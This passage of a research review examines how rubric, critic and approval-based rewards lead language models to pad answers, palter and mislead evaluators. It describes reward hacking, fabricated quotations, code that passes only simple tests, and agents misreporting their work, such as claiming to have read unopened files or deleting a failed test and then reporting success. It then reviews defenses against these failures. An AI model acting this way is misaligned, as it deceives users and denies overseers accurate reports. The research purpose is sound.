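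Suppose the invented rubric groups the urgent-care decision with two easier items, a list of warning signs and advice by age, and makes that group worth 20 points. The other six items form two groups worth 15 points each. The long answer that misses the decision gets nothing for the first group, so it scores 30 instead of 40. An answer that completes only the urgent-care group still scores 20. The long answer still wins because points from different groups add up, but its lead falls from 20 points to 10.

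Grouping also changes what the policy gains by learning each item. If the criteria hold independently, with probabilities *p_c*, then for a criterion *c* in group *g*

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_c}=\frac{W_g}{W}\prod_{d\in g,\,d\neq c}p_d.$$

Suppose the policy gives advice by age 90% of the time but gets the urgent-care decision right only 10% of the time. Going from never listing the warning signs to always listing them then raises its expected score by 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.036. If the policy gets the decision right 90% of the time, the same improvement adds 0.324, so the easy items add much only when the policy usually gets the hard one right. Under a plain sum, the improvement would add 0.1 in both cases.

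Grouping can't penalise something that no criterion mentions, so ProRubric adds a failure clause to each group, which voids the group whatever else the answer contains. For a training question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria became four groups. The group about recognising an emergency fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. However, groups inherit the weights of their criteria, so this group is worth only 59 of the 233 points, while the group about possible causes is worth 118.

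When the researchers repeated the editing test with ProRubric, naming an item raised the score by 2.2 points instead of 7.3, and recommending a needless test lowered it by 5.8. After training with ProRubric, appropriateness was 36.8 and coverage was 35.0, both higher than with the plain sum. The answer about the baby's fever shrank to 5,277 characters and met both criteria.

With ProRubric, appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's medical answers to the untrained model's in about two-thirds of the pairs where it had a clear preference, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers in 80%.

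Strict all-or-nothing rules can also do harm. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made some criteria depend on others, so that credit for using evidence depends on whether the facts are right. Cancelling the dependent credit entirely lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 66.4 to 64.0, while discounting it raised the score to 72.6. In ProRubric's own tests, giving partial credit within groups worked about as well as giving no partial credit.

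### Length, judges and the KL penalty

The trained answers were about four times as long as the originals, which may explain their low appropriateness scores. When the researchers halved the maximum length, answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. This test was limited because the shortened answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's 3,000. ProRubric's answers are better evidence that length isn't the only cause, since they averaged 9,800 characters and were still more appropriate than the shortened ones.

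All three judges measured a decline, but its size varied. It was 28.1 points according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.3 according to GPT-5.6-luna and 8.2 according to Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the model that supplied the training reward. Before training, Doubao-lite gave a pass and DeepSeek-V4-Pro a fail on about 28% of the physicians' criteria. After training, that share was about 45%, which suggests that the policy had learned to satisfy that family of judges in particular. On a separate set of answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' verdicts almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

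A KL penalty helped mainly by preventing the policy from learning. Under the plain sum, appropriateness was still only 27.9 with a penalty of β = 0.01. Raising β to 0.04 brought appropriateness back up to 49.3, but coverage was only 28.4, close to its starting value. ProRubric with the weaker penalty (β = 0.01) had nearly the same appropriateness, 48.0, and higher coverage, 30.5.

The training material doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers also trained the model to imitate answers released with RubricHub, each the highest-scoring of six on its rubric, its appropriateness score rose to 66.3, above the untrained model's. Some of that gain may come from the quality of the answers, but choosing among six by rubric score evidently did no comparable damage.

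### Missing criteria or adding up?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to penalties that rubrics leave out, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to adding up criteria that should hold together. The second paper's medical experiments with the 4-billion-parameter model bear on both explanations:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
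| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Plain sum, critical criteria weighted more heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Plain sum, one criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, one criterion added | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Tripling the weight of critical criteria, while still adding up the points, recovered none. This is good evidence that adding up points causes some of the harm.

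But adding a single criterion to the plain sum helped almost as much. The criterion, which the rubric had left out, was whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. This is close to what the appropriateness score measures, so the comparison somewhat favours the added criterion, but the plain sum still did much better with it.

Other results in the table don't separate the two explanations. ProRubric's failure clauses both add requirements and change how points combine. A judge that gives one overall mark can penalise padding even if the list doesn't mention it. Grouping the checklist items without rewording them is the cleanest test of the effect of adding up points, and in science it recovered only about 3 of the 11 points lost.

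Ryu and colleagues tried adding criteria too, with less success. They added two general criteria that required every part of an answer to be necessary and correct, but the win rate against the original model rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%. Medical rubrics in RubricHub have around thirty criteria, so two more may have carried too little weight to matter.

A separate precision score, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, worked much better. Ryu and colleagues combined it with coverage using a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. For example, coverage of 0.9 and precision of 0.1 average 0.5, but their harmonic mean is 0.18. The combined score raised the win rate to 68.0% and cut answers to about 3,500 characters, while the share of rubric points earned fell slightly, from 35.7% to 32.5%.

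An ordinary average of the two scores also prevented bloat, with precision of 55.3%, compared with 25.5% for the usual checklist reward. But it reduced coverage to 26.2%, because the policy could now make up for missing content by being precise. Adding scores together can therefore discourage padding if the quality missing from the original reward gets enough weight, though the policy may then do worse on something else.

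The two explanations seem to describe parts of the same process. Adding up points explains why a policy can miss an important decision and still score well. It doesn't fully explain why training made answers less appropriate, because a policy can add easy items without dropping anything. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model told the user to call 911, but only after more than 2,000 characters. That answer became worse because nothing in the reward penalised giving the advice so late.

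*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) withholds the whole reward if an answer fails an essential criterion, so points from other criteria can't make up for the failure. Other proposals change the criteria during training. Some update them as the model changes, while *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides some of them at random.

### Where judges preferred the trained model

The harm was clearest in medicine, where the reversals appeared in small policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The tests with 14 and 32 billion parameters covered only the verifier's mistakes. A more capable policy that usually gets the urgent-care decision right would have less to gain from easy substitutes. Physicians wrote some of the test criteria, but only language models graded the trained policies' answers.

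*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained policies for science, dialogue and writing. Without seeing a rubric, two judges compared the trained policies' answers with the untrained model's. The last column shows the change in a more general appropriateness score, which measures whether an answer puts the main request first, suits the user, avoids needless material and is clear about uncertainty.

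| | Untrained preferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained preferred by GPT-5.6-luna | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

*Percentages leave out ties and cases where the judge changed its mind when the answers swapped places.*

On writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, and its appropriateness score improved. This is strong evidence against the general claim that training on checklists makes answers worse. Both judges also preferred the trained model in dialogue, although its appropriateness score fell there, mostly because its answers included needless material.

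In science, the two judges disagreed almost completely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons, even though at most 1% of those preferred answers passed its own checks for needless material and repetition. It apparently rated the extra completeness as worth the length, while GPT-5.6-luna did not.

The subjects may differ partly because their rubrics reward different things. Naming an item without explaining it earned 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue and 1.3 in writing, but lost 0.8 in science, where criteria often require an actual derivation. This doesn't explain why writing improved, since its rubrics also rewarded unrequested material well. The researchers suggest that the writing policies may have worked the extra material into the text instead of adding it at the end, but they leave the question open.

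## Does training for approval produce true statements that mislead?

Fact-checkers and checklists score an answer one claim or criterion at a time, whereas RLHF rewards overall approval. Raters can mark an answer down for an omission or a slanted description as well as for a wrong date, but only if they notice the flaw.

Psychologists call misleading people with true statements "paltering." A salesperson who praises a fund's strong past returns but doesn't mention its high risks is paltering, even though everything they say would pass a fact-check.

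### A shopping assistant trained to please

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared small language models before and after training that rewarded them for satisfying users. The training used no critic or fact-checker. In a simulated online shop, a user chooses among three products but can see only their prices. The user asks an AI assistant about a feature, such as whether a phone supports 5G, and the assistant answers from a table of features that may be incomplete.

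Liang and colleagues took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and made three versions of the table. One showed that the product had the feature the user wanted, another showed that it didn't, and a third left the matter open. Getting the right feature at the lowest price would please the user most, so a "yes" tends to earn a high rating whether or not it is true. Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, claimed that the feature was present this often:

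| Assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the model mostly answered yes. Averaged over the three versions, the share of its claims that matched the information it had fell from 71% to 44%. Over 80% of answers in the shop now received the top satisfaction rating.

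These flaws didn't move into framing. A false statement that a phone supports 5G is a local flaw that anyone with the table could catch, but nobody checked the table during training, so the model wasn't penalized for false claims.

The model doesn't seem to have become confused about the products. Liang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to estimate *p*, the probability the model assigned to a statement being true, and compared it with *y*, which is 1 if the model told the user that the statement was true and 0 if it said the opposite. Their "bullshit index" is

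$$\text{BI}=1-|r(p,y)|,$$

where *r* is the correlation between the two. It is near 0 if the model's claims follow its own estimates and near 1 if they are unrelated. (A model that always says the reverse of what it believes also scores near 0, because a liar pays attention to the truth.) Training raised the index by 0.285.

### Paltering became more harmful

Liang and colleagues also had an AI judge label answers for paltering and three other faults: unverified claims (assertions made without evidence), weasel words (noncommittal phrases such as "may help in some cases") and empty rhetoric (language that adds nothing of substance). All four became more common in the shop. Paltering rose by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%.

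To estimate how much each fault hurt users, Liang and colleagues fitted a linear regression,

$$Y=\beta_0+\beta_E E+\beta_W W+\beta_P P+\beta_U U+\varepsilon,$$

in which *Y* measures how well the user's purchase turned out, and the other variables record whether the answer contained empty rhetoric (*E*), weasel words (*W*), paltering (*P*) or unverified claims (*U*). Each coefficient is the expected change in *Y* when an answer has that fault and the other three stay the same.

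| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Paltering | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Weasel words | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Empty rhetoric | +0.11 | +0.08 |

Before training, paltering and unverified claims were about equally harmful. After training, the harm associated with paltering had nearly doubled, and it was clearly the most harmful of the four.

The regression doesn't show that paltering caused all of this harm. It doesn't control for the product, so if the trained model paltered mainly when the honest answer was bad news, the coefficient may partly reflect those situations rather than the paltering. The labels are also subjective. People hardly agreed on them (0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although the AI judge matched the majority's verdict in 70% to 90% of cases.

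Even so, this is direct evidence for the growth claim, because the same judge looked for paltering before and after training. It gives little support to the composition claim, because unverified claims rose almost as much as paltering and plainly false claims rose sharply. On net harm, a shopper who needed accurate information would have been better off with the untrained model.

### What a fact-checker might have changed

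Adding a fact-checker could turn false claims into paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Suppose a user asks whether the cheapest phone supports 5G, and it doesn't. In this invented example, an honest "no" earns an average satisfaction rating of 2, a false "yes" earns 5, and "it works on all the major networks", which is true but dodges the question, earns 4. Without a checker, training favours the false answer. If a checker's penalty brings that answer's score below 4, training favours the dodge instead.

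If a checker catches a share *c* of false claims and cancels the reward for them, the false answer earns 5 × (1 − *c*) on average, so the evasive answer earns the most once *c* exceeds 20%. Improving the checker further never makes the honest answer the best choice, because the evasive answer contains nothing false. The honest answer earns the most only if the evaluator catches more than 60% of the false claims and also more than half of the palters.

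Liang and colleagues didn't train a model this way, so their results only suggest what would happen. The closest evidence comes from the experiments with factuality rewards, in which models made fewer unsupported claims but gave less relevant answers.

### People who ran out of time

An earlier experiment tested whether training models for approval makes people worse at spotting their wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was right and ten minutes to judge each program.

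For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained one policy on a reward model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments and another on a general reward model built from users' preferences between chatbots. They measured how often evaluators approved a wrong answer (the false-positive rate), using only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | False positives before | False positives after | Change in overall approval |
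|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so the extra approval was almost entirely undeserved. The evaluators were no less careful with the trained model, since they used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, correctness improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

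The time limit probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Evaluators who couldn't finish the passage had to rely on the model's argument, much like the partly informed evaluators in Lang and colleagues' theory. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. People with more time, or with a critic that had read the passage, might have been harder to mislead.

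Some of the persuasive arguments selectively quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, while others used invented evidence. In one case, the trained model made up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. A program that searched the passage for each quotation would have caught the fake quotations. Wen and colleagues described these tactics from examples and didn't count them, so the study can't show whether misleading truths increased faster than falsehoods.

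### Programs that pass the obvious tests

The programming task came closer to training against a checker. In a pilot study, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval.

The trained model learned to avoid errors that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Its incorrect programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, while the original model's incorrect programs typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to find.

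The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read. They contained fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code that each do one job) and had more complicated control flow. No single line makes a program hard to read, so this is a non-local flaw, and it became more common as the easily noticed errors became rarer. That fits the growth claim and probably the composition claim. But the full tests still catch the remaining bugs, and nobody had told the model to write clear code. The reward was also much cruder than a modern critic, which would read the program as well as run it.

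### Written critiques without training

Pleasing a critic can cause problems even if the model's parameters never change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one copy of a language model commented on a college application essay and scored it, and another copy rewrote the essay in response. The two copies repeated this five times for each of 23 human-written essays. Human annotators then scored every draft using the same criteria as the AI judge, without seeing the earlier drafts.

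With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the annotators' scores, which fell in the final round. The judge and the annotators agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation, where both sets of scores kept rising. The annotators' scores for depth of ideas, vividness of detail and the writer's voice either stopped improving after the first rewrite or fell towards the end.

This is close to the pattern that the argument about critics predicts, because a grammatical mistake is in one place, while a distinctive voice belongs to the whole essay. But the judge did score depth and style, as instructed, and it raised those scores as the drafts changed. It failed because it misjudged them, which is a different problem from commenting only on single sentences.

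The history shared by the judge and the rewriter seems to have mattered a great deal. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each draft without the earlier exchange, gave scores similar to the annotators'. The gap between the judge and the annotators also became statistically insignificant when the judge and the rewriter saw different numbers of earlier drafts. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared context leads both copies to misread the criteria in the same way.

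GPT-4 had a milder version of the problem, and the annotators also thought its later drafts improved. Both models are old, and the experiment involved only 23 original essays and no training. It suggests that a critic can reward changes that readers don't value, but it can't show how large the effect would be if training reinforced those changes over thousands of essays.

### The same facts, arranged differently

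Paltering can work by leaving facts out or presenting them in a flattering way. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, separated the two by giving models a fixed set of facts and changing only the instructions. Each of the 160 scenarios contained three facts in favour of a decision and three against it. Twelve model configurations summarised the facts twice, once as neutral advisers and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as enrolling more families in an insurance plan. The instructions never told the models to mislead.

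The models rarely omitted unfavourable facts. Neutral summaries left out 0.40% of them, and goal-driven summaries left out 1.48%, almost four times the rate.

Order and wording changed much more. Giannouris and colleagues compared every favourable fact with every unfavourable one and found that, with an institutional goal, the favourable fact came first about 11 percentage points more often. An AI judge also scored the wording of each fact as favouring the goal (1), neutral (0) or working against it (−1). The average score rose by 0.20, equivalent to a fifth of the facts moving from neutral to favouring the goal. Wording shifted significantly in all twelve configurations, and larger models weren't consistently better.

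One summary of the insurance plan described the $8,900 annual maximum for out-of-pocket costs as "just $8,900". It presented the lack of cover outside the plan's network, except in listed emergencies, as an "emergency safety net". A fact-checker would accept the first phrase, and someone checking the summary against a list of the six facts would mark both facts as present. The summary also claimed that the restriction kept premiums low. None of the six facts supported this, but the study's scores didn't count invented claims.

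Some of these changes had little effect on readers. Two annotators compared pairs of summaries without knowing which was goal-driven. They judged the goal-driven summary more misleading 56% of the time in the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, compared with 14% in the 25 pairs with the lowest.

*JANUS* shows that current models can slant a summary while keeping nearly all the facts. It doesn't test training, but training wouldn't need to create this ability. If a developer rewarded approval and used critics to punish both false statements and missing facts, changing the order and wording would be the easiest way left for a model to win approval. The result also suggests that omissions won't appear in every task. Six short facts are easy to include, as in the summarising tasks where critics were good at finding gaps, but a model with hundreds of pages to choose from has far more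 room to leave things out.

Instructions can also increase outright invention. Liang and colleagues told assistants to serve both a user and an institution with conflicting interests, and did not restrict the assistants to a fixed list of facts. GPT-4o-mini's paltering rose by 9.7%, but its unverified claims rose by 26.1%.

### What models leave out of reports on their own work

An AI agent that works alone for hours usually has to report what it did. The reader often sees only that final report, so leaving out a failure may be the easiest way to make the work look good.

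In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a method for training language models, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) compared the results with a recent human invention that the agents hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5's achieved none.

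Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only briefly and only for some measures, while Sol didn't mention them in its own. Both agents described their methods in detail but didn't make clear that the methods had little effect, borrowed from existing work, or both. Owen and Bye concluded that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", but that researchers would have to check everything in them.

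These reports resemble the payroll memo. Someone checking each sentence against the agent's code would have found little to correct, but a reader would have believed that the agent had invented something useful. But they are only a few write-ups of one very hard task, and Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much the inflated results reflected deliberate cheating or confusion.

A larger test found similar omissions alongside plain falsehoods. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked twelve leading agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of runs, the agent didn't open some of the files. In about four-fifths of those, or roughly half of all runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Runs with these misleading reports missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs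 that covered every file.

If an agent falsely claims to have read every file, the flaw is local because it is contained in a single sentence. But a critic who sees only the report can't refute the claim. A simple program could refute it by checking a log of the files the agent opened.

Serious cases appear to be much less common in everyday use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the AI research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding agent sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, noted the deletion in its private reasoning, and then reported that it had converted the tests. The 2% figure counts only severe cases, and in many real tasks an agent has less to hide than when it reviews a large collection of files.

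Newer models aren't always more candid. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for two models released in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both models performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. This compares finished models, which may differ in many ways, so it can't identify which part of training was responsible.

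False statements still appear in work reports, too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test designed to tempt models into cheating. At first, peralice thought the automatic graders had wrongly accused Fable 5.2, but on closer inspection found that the model had described its solutions using numbers that differed from those in its code. These findings are very tentative, according to peralice. A critic could catch this kind of error by comparing the description with the code line by line.

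A model may also leave something out for reasons unrelated to approval. *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) gave models the role of a research agent that had made a potentially dangerous discovery and had to report its progress. When the instructions mentioned that such reports often leak to the military, GPT-5.6 left the discovery out of 93% of its reports. The discovery was the agent's greatest success, so hiding it would hardly have made the work look better.

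## Which changes to the critics or the training reduce the shift?

Goodhart's law is a problem for fixed measures. If a critic changes whenever the policy finds a weakness in it, the policy can't keep exploiting the same weakness. This works as long as the critic keeps raising new objections that the policy can only meet by doing good work in general, even if the critic doesn't get steadily better.

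Updating a critic still requires some way to define what counts as a flaw. Suppose the developers of the invented critic that catches 90% of local errors and 10% of omissions retrain it after every round on the policy's latest answers, using labels from people who check each sentence against its source. The critic might then catch 95% of local errors, but it would get no better at catching omissions because the labels don't cover them. Full answers would pass 52.5% of the time instead of 55%, and evasive ones 81% instead of 82%, so evasion would have a slightly larger advantage than before. Retraining removes the incentive to evade only if the labels also record omissions and the critic learns to catch about 40% of them.

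### Refitting the critic as the policy changes

In reinforcement learning, "critic" often means a model that numerically estimates how well an attempt will turn out. Such a critic doesn't write critiques, but it allows a clean comparison between a frozen critic and one that keeps learning.

In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, Han, Hu and Liu (2026) used a critic to train a small language model on puzzles. In Game24, the model has to make 24 from four given numbers. It drafts its whole answer at once and refines the draft in steps. Partway through, the critic estimates the chance that the finished answer will be correct, and training adjusts the model to raise that estimate.

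When the critic stayed frozen, its estimate for the training puzzles rose from about 3 logits to over 80. (A logit is the logarithm of the odds, so 3 means a 95% chance of success and 80 means near certainty.) Over the same period, the model's true success rate on those puzzles fell from 78% to zero. On puzzles that the model hadn't trained on, the results were:

| Critic | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
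|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44.0% | – |
| Frozen | 49.3% | 0.5% |
| Refitted | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| Refitted, but with less information | 47.0% | 12.9% |

Han and colleagues refitted the critic after every change to the policy, using new answers that a program had marked right or wrong. Training the frozen critic more beforehand didn't prevent the collapse, because the policy still learned to produce answers that the critic misjudged within a few hundred updates.

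The critic in the last row also kept learning, but it wasn't given the model's latest prediction of the finished answer. The policy improved briefly and then collapsed. A critic of the payroll memo would be in a similar position if its developers updated it every week but never gave it the supplier's contract.

This experiment is an imperfect guide to written critiques for two reasons. First, the policy followed the critic's gradient directly, which probably exposes blind spots faster than learning from the scores of finished answers. Second, the critic was refitted using ground truth from a program. Nobody has such a program for advice, so an adaptive critic of advice would depend on other judges, who may share its blind spots.

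### A frozen critic that held up

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a critic on about 560,000 maths solutions that a program had checked. They then froze the critic and used it as the only reward to train a 4-billion-parameter model, and training did not collapse.

At first this failed too. The critic gave longer solutions lower scores even when they were equally correct, so a policy rewarded with the raw score stopped reasoning. Its solutions became 73% shorter within 100 steps, and its accuracy fell by 17 points. The researchers then changed the reward to

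$$\hat r=\mathbf{1}\big[\,v-b(\ell)>\tau\,\big],$$

where *v* is the critic's score, *b*(ℓ) corrects for the solution's length ℓ, and τ is a threshold. A solution earns 1 if its corrected score is above the threshold and 0 if it isn't.

With this reward, the policy averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks. A policy trained on program-checked answers averaged 41.8%, and the model both started from averaged 40.0%. Solution lengths stayed within 13% of their starting value for more than 300 steps.

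The threshold mattered because a solution gained nothing from scoring far above it. When the researchers kept the length correction but removed the threshold, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 21.2% to 29.2%, higher than any policy trained on checked answers reached, and then fell to 16.2%. By that point the average solution stated its own answer 68 times, up from about two. The policy rarely repeated itself word for word, and the critic's average score stayed close to the true success rate, so neither measure revealed the problem.

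So a fixed critic can be usable if the reward is capped and training puts little pressure on the model. Even program-checked answers improved this policy by less than two points, which suggests that it was under much less pressure than the puzzle-solving model. But Li and colleagues could correct for length only because they had noticed the critic's bias against it. A threshold wouldn't help with a critic that overlooks omissions, because an answer that omits something important would still score above it.

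### Hiding criteria at random

Without changing the critic, *Rubric Dropout* removes a random share of the rubric at each training step, such as half, and scores all the answers to a prompt on the remaining criteria. If half the criteria are removed, a policy that has learned to satisfy "well-organized" with a stock template earns nothing for it about half the time. The method needs no extra calls to the critic.

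The paper works out what this does to an answer's lead over other answers to the same prompt. Let *u* be the lead under the full rubric, before the training algorithm rescales it, and *f* the share of criteria removed. Let δ_k be the difference between the answer's result on criterion *k* and the average result. If each criterion drops out independently, the lead has

$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\,u,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2.$$

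Suppose one answer leads by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria. With half the criteria removed at random, both lead by 5 points on average. But the standard deviation is 5 for the first and only 1.6 for the second, so the policy gets a much noisier signal about the first.

This noise should slow tricks that depend on one criterion. It may also slow the learning of important things that only one criterion covers, such as when a feverish baby needs urgent care. Because the average lead only shrinks, random removal can't create a penalty for an omission that no criterion mentions. The paper treats the calculation as motivation for the method and doesn't claim that it explains the results.

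The researchers trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics. A stronger judge scored the models' answers to other questions, using rubrics that weren't part of training. For the largest model, removing half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

Dropout mostly slowed the decline. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. In medicine, removing 60% of the criteria led to a slightly lower score than using the ordinary rubric, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer.

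The medical gains may be partly luck. With the 4-billion-parameter model, removing half the criteria raised the score from 23.2% to 26.2%, the largest medical gain in the paper. But a second run with the same settings scored 23.1%. Almost every other result comes from a single run.

Rubrics often contain criteria that repeat each other in different words, which weakens the method. If each of two such criteria has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. The researchers therefore also tried removing similar criteria together. This raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, although the two medical runs at 4 billion parameters again gave conflicting results on whether it helped.

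Some of the improvement was in content that policies tend to leave out. In medicine, the largest model met 44.0% of the criteria about taking the user's situation into account, up from 31.3%. In science, it met 55.9% of the criteria that asked for a comparison, up from 41.9%. But these were omissions that someone had already listed in a rubric. No judge compared whole answers without a rubric, which is the comparison that reversed the result in the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

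### Checking that the required content is there

Mahmoud and colleagues found that verifiers sometimes credit an answer with something it leaves out. To measure how often this happens, Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 answers from training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that a particular criterion required, while keeping the general remarks around it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the full answer, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. A policy trained against these judges would lose little by leaving out the required content and keeping the general remarks.

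In one case, the user asked how often to have checkups after a heart procedure and whether this varied by region. The rubric required a question about where the user lived. The policy's answer had no such question, only a note that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge counted the criterion as met.

Fan and Yoon's method penalizes such omissions more heavily. For each criterion, the judge scores whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether that content is supported. Only the lowest of these scores counts. On most tasks, a small reader model also answers multiple-choice questions using only the policy's answer, and the policy gets a higher reward if the reader answers correctly. If the policy's answer omits a fact that a question asks about, the reader usually has to guess.

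The rubric also changes during training. After each stage, a model looks at the policy's recent answers and rewords criteria that were too vague. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". Criteria also get more weight if they are of a type that the policy often fails.

These are the accuracy scores of a 4-billion-parameter model on HealthBench-Hard, the most difficult part of the medical benchmark:

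| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8 |
| Ordinary rubric reward | 10.6 |
| MetaRubric | 13.0 |
| MetaRubric with wording and weights fixed | 9.9 |
| New policy trained on MetaRubric's final rubric | 9.0 |

The last two rows suggest that most of the benefit came from changing the rubric as the policy changed. A policy trained on the finished rubric from the start gained almost nothing. This is some of the best evidence that adapting written criteria helps, but each figure comes from one run. A different training algorithm scored 13.3 on the same test with no changes to the rubric, although MetaRubric came first in 19 of 21 comparisons across models and benchmarks.

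A revision to the rubric has to keep the original requirement, because otherwise the rubric might drift towards whatever the policy already does. But this rule also stops the rubric from gaining new requirements, so training never penalizes an omission that the first version didn't cover. The method handles padding better, because a score for relevance, coherence and concision can cut the rubric reward by up to half. Chen and colleagues' relevance term similarly made up for what a fact-checker missed.

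Fan and Yoon measured omissions by testing how many questions about the HealthBench-Hard cases a reader model could answer. It could answer 34.9% after MetaRubric training and 31.1% after ordinary rubric training. But training had rewarded the policy for helping the same reader with similar questions, so the reader wasn't fully held out. The study also doesn't compare whole answers without a rubric.

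### Finding criteria that nobody wrote down

A rubric needs new criteria to penalise a new kind of flaw. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gets them by comparing the policy's answers with each other during training. In its example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer includes only this fact, while another adds a true but unnecessary remark about what happens in acid. Both get full marks, but comparing them reveals the padding, and a model can then write a criterion against it.

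Comparing two answers can also reveal an omission if only one of them has it. In the invented example of full and evasive answers, 20% of answers were evasive at the start, so a random pair contained one of each 32% of the time. After ten rounds, 93% of answers were evasive, and only 13% of pairs contained one of each. If every answer leaves out the same thing, comparing them won't reveal it. Comparisons are therefore most useful early in training, or when one of the answers comes from an earlier version of the policy.

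*RLAC* (2025) trains a critic to name the criterion that each answer is most likely to fail. An external checker then decides whether the answer fails it. The policy learns to pass these checks, while the critic learns to find criteria that the policy fails. This requires little checking, because the checker examines one criterion per answer instead of a whole list.

A critic that targeted a missed urgent-care decision directly would also stop a policy from making up for it with easy items, whereas ProRubric's grouping only reduced the reward for doing so. But the critic needs some way to judge which failures matter most. If it always picked the failure it could identify most confidently, a forgotten tip about fluids would be penalized as much as a missed emergency.

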